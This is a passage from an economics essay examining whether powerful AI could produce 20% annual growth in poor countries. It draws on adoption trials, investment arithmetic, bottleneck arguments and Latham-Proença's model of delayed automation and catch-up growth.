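Here *s* is the sector's share of the economy, *u* is the share of that sector using the tool, and *g* is how much more those users produce. Suppose farming makes up 20% of a country's economy, and farms producing half of that output adopt an AI adviser that raises their output by 10%. National output rises by 1%. If the adviser takes ten years to spread, it adds about 0.1 percentage points to annual growth during those years and nothing after that. To add ten percentage points a year for ten years, technology would have to multiply the output of the whole economy by about 2.6.

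Even this calculation may be too generous, because a tool can have different effects once everyone has it. A shop in a trial may grow by taking customers from the shop next door. If all farmers harvest more maize, the price falls, which helps people who buy maize but reduces what farmers earn. Trials can also understate the gains, because they usually change one thing at a time. Better diagnosis does much more good in a clinic that also has the right medicines, but a trial of a diagnostic tool alone would not measure the benefit of improving both.

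Most trials also measure learning or medical care rather than output, and better teaching doesn't raise GDP until the students start work. The same delay affects some of Amodei's hopes for medicine, which he expects to contribute much of the second ten points. *Twenty-Year Economic Impacts of Deworming* (Joan Hamory, Edward Miguel and colleagues, 2021) followed Kenyan children who had taken part in a school deworming programme. Those who received two to three extra years of treatment earned 13% more per hour as adults than those who received less. Few technologies spread as easily as deworming pills, which are cheap and easy to take. But the gain in earnings took two decades to measure, while Amodei's scenario covers 5 to 10 years. A cure for malaria would raise output sooner, by letting sick adults return to work.

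### Is there enough work for AI to improve?

The World Bank is optimistic about "small AI", its term for cheap tools that do a narrow task and work where power, internet access and devices are scarce. One example is Nuru, a phone app that works offline and has identified diseased crops from their leaves more accurately than government farm advisers. In Ghana, an AI mathematics tutor called Rori teaches by text message on basic phones. Two half-hour sessions a week for eight months produced nearly a year's worth of extra learning for about $5 per student. Training enough doctors, teachers and farm advisers can take generations, so the Bank argues that AI could do "in a decade what might otherwise take a century".

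The leapfrogging argument is that AI could let developing countries skip a stage of development, as much of Africa skipped landlines. Sceptics reply that AI is most useful for office work, while more than half the workers in low-income countries are farmers. The OECD's *AI and the Global Productivity Divide* (2025) similarly concludes that poorer countries risk gaining less because they have few of the knowledge-intensive services where AI raises productivity most. Advice from AI may not help a farmer who already knows that her field needs fertiliser but lacks the money to buy it. M-Pesa, a mobile money service, succeeded because it solved a problem people had, which was moving money safely.

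The sceptics are right about automation, but less clearly right about AI that assists workers. The World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) estimates that generative AI could automate 4.5% of jobs in developing countries, compared with 14.2% in rich ones. But it could make people more productive in 16.2% of jobs in developing countries, close to the 18.7% in rich ones. Differences in the types of jobs people do explain only part of the 36-to-one gap in ChatGPT use, since the share of jobs suited to AI is only about three times as high in rich countries as in the poorest.

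Even so, the Bank's growth estimates are modest. In its most optimistic scenario, AI raises potential growth (the rate an economy can sustain) in developing countries from 4.1 to 4.9% a year during the 2020s. Rich countries gain much more, going from 1.2 to 3.6%. *AI can lift sub-Saharan Africa’s GDP by 4% if key barriers addressed* (Paul, 2026) reports an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could add nearly 4% to the region's GDP over a decade, or about 0.4 percentage points a year, if governments fix the gaps in power, internet access and data infrastructure. Both estimates are for AI much like today's. Powerful AI that could invent new crops and run robots could improve far more work.

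David Grigorian of the Center for Global Development argues in *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (2026) that heavily indebted governments have little money to build their own AI industries. He sees a better opportunity in adopting AI, which first requires them to improve governance and give businesses the conditions to use it productively.

The half of Amodei's 20% growth that would come from technology may also depend on good government, as the history of mobile money suggests. Kenya's central bank let a telephone company launch M-Pesa before any law on mobile money existed. Nigeria's central bank kept telephone companies from running such services for years, and mobile money remained small there even though Nigerians had plenty of phones.

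## Evidence from economic models: automation, investment and delay

Growth of 20% a year would take an enormous amount of investment, whatever set it off. To produce more, an economy usually needs more capital, meaning machines, buildings, roads and power lines. Suppose a country's capital is worth three times its annual output, a fairly typical ratio, and 5% of it wears out each year. If the ratio stays at three, capital has to grow by 20% a year along with output, and the country also has to replace what wears out. It must therefore invest

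(0.20 + 0.05) × 3 = 75% of output

China's investment share peaked at a little under half of output around 2011, and few countries have ever invested more. At an investment share of 47%, the same formula gives growth of about 10.7%, close to China's rate during its boom.

A poor country that invests a quarter of its output has three-quarters left for households and public services. Raising investment to 75% would cut the amount left for them by two-thirds, and even with 20% annual growth it would take six years to return to its old level. People who already spend most of their income on food couldn't live through such a cut, so the country would have to get much of the money from abroad.

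A jump in productivity would reduce the investment needed for a time. If AI helped a country run its existing factories, ports and farms much better, output could grow by 20% a year while capital grew by only 10%. The country would then have to invest 45% of output in the first year and about 29% after five years. But by the tenth year each dollar of capital would have to produce 2.4 times as much as it does now. Once the improvements slowed, further growth at 20% would again need investment on the original scale.

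### Do bottlenecks rule out 20% growth?

In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2025) doubts that AI will bring such growth to any country, rich or poor. He argues that the better AI becomes, the more everything else holds growth back. If AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the number of new drugs would depend on how fast regulators could approve them. He also expects government, health care and education to adopt AI slowly. These sectors tend to take up a growing share of the economy as other sectors become more productive, which economists call cost disease. He guesses that AI will add half a percentage point to annual growth.

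An example Cowen gave in Patel's 2024 interview *Tyler Cowen* illustrates the institutional objection. Most of sub-Saharan Africa still lacks reliable clean water, although the intelligence needed to supply it isn't scarce.

Some of Cowen's other evidence applies mainly to rich countries. He notes that growth in North America, a frontier economy, has rarely strayed far from 2% a year. When Patel brought up China's decades of 10% growth, Cowen replied that China had started from about $200 per head. Many African countries are still poor enough to have a lot of catching up to do, so his reply is consistent with much faster growth there than in the United States.

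The main counter-argument is that AI could remove the most important bottleneck, human labour. A factory that doubles its robots but keeps the same staff doesn't double its output, because the staff can't keep up. If machines could do every task, including building more machines, doubling them would double output, and some of that output could go into still more machines. In *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2026) review the relevant models and conclude that full automation of production would greatly raise growth, even without automated research.

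In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) explain this mechanism and accept that it works in theory, but they think double-digit growth in rich countries is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4 to 5% a more reasonable baseline. Growth in double digits would require automation to spread quickly through the whole economy and AI to automate research. People would have to keep spending on what machines make, instead of shifting to things that still need human workers or scarce materials. Firms would need customers and a reason to invest, and cyberattacks using AI would have to leave most of the gain intact.

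The need for customers conflicts with the need for investment. In *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, Rungcharoenkitkul (2026) argues that automation on this scale would raise the share of output going to investment, shrinking the consumer market and reducing the potential reward for further AI innovation.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Anthropic Institute at Amodei's own company, considers three scenarios up to 2030. Annual GDP growth reaches 15% only in the extreme scenario, where AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth.

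Poor countries could exceed all of these figures by adding catch-up growth to whatever growth rich countries achieve. China grew by 10% a year when rich countries were growing by 2 or 3%. But it is unclear how soon poor countries would get the machines.

### A model of late automation

Rafael Latham-Proença makes grants to speed up catch-up growth at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. His model, in Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), assumes that AI will transform rich economies and asks what happens to the others. It treats an economy as a long list of tasks, such as driving a truck or filing taxes, which either people or machines can do. Output is

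*Y* = (*K* / *f*)ᶠ × (*L* / (1 − *f*))¹⁻ᶠ

Here *K* is the amount of machinery, *L* is the number of workers and *f* is the share of tasks that machines do. Doubling the machinery raises output by 32% if machines do 40% of tasks, by 87% if they do 90%, and by 100% if they do all of them. As *f* rises, the shortage of workers matters less and growth speeds up.

Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, the technical note to the model, takes the rate of growth under full automation from earlier work by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh:

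growth = investment share × output per unit of capital − wear = 0.56 × 0.5 − 0.10 = 18%

This rearranges the same investment formula, with capital worth twice annual output instead of three times. So even a fully automated economy would have to invest 56% of its output, more than China did at its peak. Latham-Proença calls the 18% a published benchmark, not an empirical estimate.

He assumes that rich countries take 15 years to automate fully, starting slowly, speeding up and then levelling off. Software and research could change within a few years, but he allows about another decade for factories, power supplies, regulation and the reorganisation of firms. He also assumes that poor countries follow the same path ten years later.

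Low wages are one reason for the delay. Suppose a robot costs $50,000 a year to own and run. In Seattle it replaces a worker who costs $65,000, so the employer saves $15,000. In Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, the worker costs $2,000, so the employer would lose $48,000. Poor countries also pay higher interest rates, and many lack the steady electricity and skilled managers that machines need.

The model combines these into a single cost disadvantage. If machines compare ten times less favourably with workers in a poor country than in a rich one, and machine costs halve every three years, the lag is

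3 × log₂(10) ≈ 10 years

because a tenfold fall in cost takes about 3.3 halvings. Wages in the example differ by more than thirtyfold, which would give a lag of 15 years. But Latham-Proença compares the cost of getting a task done, and a worker in Malawi, with poorer equipment and support, typically completes fewer tasks a day.

Nobody has measured the tenfold disadvantage. Latham-Proença chose a ten-year lag mainly from Comin and Mestieri's data on past technologies, allowing six to eight years for arrival and a few more for low intensity of use. He then calculated that a tenfold disadvantage would produce the same lag. This shows that the ten-year figure is coherent, but isn't separate evidence for it.

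After 25 years, average income in low- and middle-income countries outside China is about a fifth of what it would have been without the lag. These countries miss ten years of a 16-percentage-point boost to annual growth, and *e*^(0.16 × 10) is about 5. In the model, their income per head rises from $4,200 to about $22,000 instead of $108,000. Ordinary growth of 2.5% a year, without AI, would raise it to about $7,800. They are much better off with AI, but they lose most of the possible gain to the delay.

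In the model, growth in poor countries passes 10% a year in about year 19 and comes close to Amodei's 20% only in year 25, when it reaches 18.5%. If the transition starts when powerful AI appears, these countries get no boost during the first ten years, the whole period Amodei writes about.

The outcome also depends heavily on how much work machines eventually take over. The table keeps the ten-year lag and varies the share of today's human tasks that machines automate.

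| Share of human tasks automated | Rich-country growth after 15 years | Poor-country growth after 25 years | Poor-country income after 25 years, compared with no lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18% | 18.5% | 20% |
| 75% | 12.1% | 12.6% | 36% |
| 50% | 7.7% | 8.2% | 57% |

### What the model assumes about institutions

Rasmus Andersen, who wrote the *AGI Growth Atlas*, objected to a draft of the post, arguing that poorer countries have often never completed the curve. A fixed lag implies that every country eventually gets everything. Britain's income per head was about five times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's now. Much of the world still lacks full access to electricity, generations after its invention.

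Latham-Proença agreed that his assumption is probably too optimistic. He acknowledges in his technical note that lasting differences in institutions could shrink the boost as well as delay it. On the table's figures, a poor country that stalled after automating half of its human tasks would end up growing at about 8% a year instead of 18.5%.

Institutions can also enter the model by raising the cost of using machines, but the effect is mild. If bad courts and an unreliable power supply double that cost, the country waits three more years for it to halve. This may be a fair account of high tariffs or expensive loans, but it is a poor account of a government that might seize the factory, because an investor who expects that won't buy the machines even when they are cheap.

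The lag could be shorter than in the past, since automation would pay far better than tractors or telephones did. Latham-Proença thinks such returns would lead to earlier adoption where weak incentives are the obstacle, but might do little where countries lack skills, electricity or the foreign currency to buy machines. AI might itself ease the skills shortage, for example by helping a Nigerian firm run a chemical plant when it can't find enough engineers.

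His 18% and the International Monetary Fund estimate that Paul reported, a total gain of nearly 4% for sub-Saharan Africa over ten years, rest on different assumptions and cover different periods. Latham-Proença says the IMF doesn't assume full automation and allows for regulation and other obstacles. His own figure assumes that robots can do almost all physical work, from cooking to construction, and that machines can build more machines without running short of workers. If his transition started today, poor countries would get nothing from it in the first decade, so the IMF estimate is more optimistic for those ten years.

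### Why automation may close the export route

Automation could also undermine the strategy behind Amodei's 10% precedent. South Korea and other East Asian economies grew by exporting goods made with cheap labour, starting with simple products such as textiles. AI Frontiers' *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies* (2025) compares a garment worker who earns $3 a day with an American who earns $150. A wage gap that wide can outweigh the cost of slower machines and shipping. In the export factories, workers and managers also learned skills that they later took to other firms.

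If a robot can sew a shirt for about the same cost in Ohio as in Dhaka, a manufacturer no longer gains from Dhaka's low wages and has more reason to build near customers, reliable power and engineers who can repair the robots. A poor country then loses the export income it would have used to buy foreign machinery, and its firms lose a market far larger than the domestic one.

Services exported over the internet may not be a substitute. Kenya hopes to create a million jobs in five years through outsourced office work, but AI can already do much of the work that call centres and data-entry firms sell. Factory work looks safer for now, and AI Frontiers concedes that it is too early for concrete evidence of AI's effect on manufacturing.

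How much AI limits export-led growth depends on robots. Coefficient Giving acknowledges in its post that if AI automates office work but not physical work, poor countries could use their large young workforces to specialise in making physical goods for export. But growth in the model would then level off well below 18%. Robots good enough to bring growth near Amodei's figure would also take away the advantage of cheap labour. If an AI finance minister then recommended South Korea's strategy, it might no longer work.

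### Data centres, drug firms and owning the machines

Dwarkesh Patel put this problem to Amodei in his February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Patel said catch-up growth happens because poor countries have underused workers, whom capital and know-how from rich countries can put to work. He argued that this mechanism fails if labour is no longer scarce, and asked whether the hope was simply to rely on philanthropy.

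Amodei replied that philanthropy should play some role but that growth is stronger when it comes from within a country. He suggested building data centres in Africa, as long as China didn't own them, and making sure some of the new AI-driven drug companies start in the developing world. People would still help found such companies and supervise the AI, at least during the transition. Earlier in the interview, he had said that growth would come very easily with powerful AI and that distributing its benefits would be the hard part.

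These industries would avoid some of the obstacles facing a clothing exporter, since neither depends on cheap labour. But a data centre employs few people once it is built, and if a foreign company owns it, most of the profit goes abroad. The host country gains mainly through taxes, electricity sales and cheaper access to computing. Both industries also depend heavily on institutions. A data centre needs constant power and an owner confident that the government won't seize it, and a drug company needs trustworthy clinical trials and a competent regulator. Amodei's answer is therefore a possible plan for a well-governed poor country, but it doesn't include a way for a badly governed one to develop the institutions these industries need.

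Latham-Proença offers a more developed answer in *How to accelerate catch-up growth after transformative AI* (October 2026). He argues that if robots produce most of the growth, their owners will get rich, so poor countries should help their own firms acquire as many productive machines as possible. He prefers this to buying shares in AI companies or relying on money sent home by workers abroad. Governments would find out what stops local firms from investing in technology and remove the obstacle. Higher incomes could then pay for more machines.

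He admits that the outlook at first seems close to hopeless. Fast growth in rich countries would attract the world's capital and push up interest rates, just when poor countries needed to borrow and found it harder to export. AI would automate office work in its early stages, which would do little for a country such as the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where most people farm. With little income to invest, the country would fall further behind each year.

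Tadepalli (2026), in *Six takes on AI and global development*, considers this the most optimistic growth strategy. A country can import self-driving tractors or warehouse robots within months, whereas educating a workforce takes a generation. To pay for the machines, governments could borrow abroad or, as in East Asia, hold down interest on household savings so that firms can borrow cheaply. Tadepalli also warns that higher world interest rates could push indebted countries into default. And because most of the new income would go to the machines' owners, ordinary people would benefit only if governments redistributed it, at a time when rulers would need workers less.

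The proposal partly answers the objection about absorptive capacity. Much of the know-how would be built into the machines, so a farm might need fewer trained staff to spray crops with a drone than by conventional methods. Looking for what stops firms from investing is also a sensible way to find a binding constraint. But finding the constraint won't remove it if, for example, a minister is protecting a relative's monopoly.

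Cheap credit carries a similar risk, because officials can steer it to their friends. South Korea limited this by tying loans to how much a firm exported, a test that was hard to pass with political connections alone. If automation rules out export-led growth, governments will need another way to tell productive firms from favoured ones.
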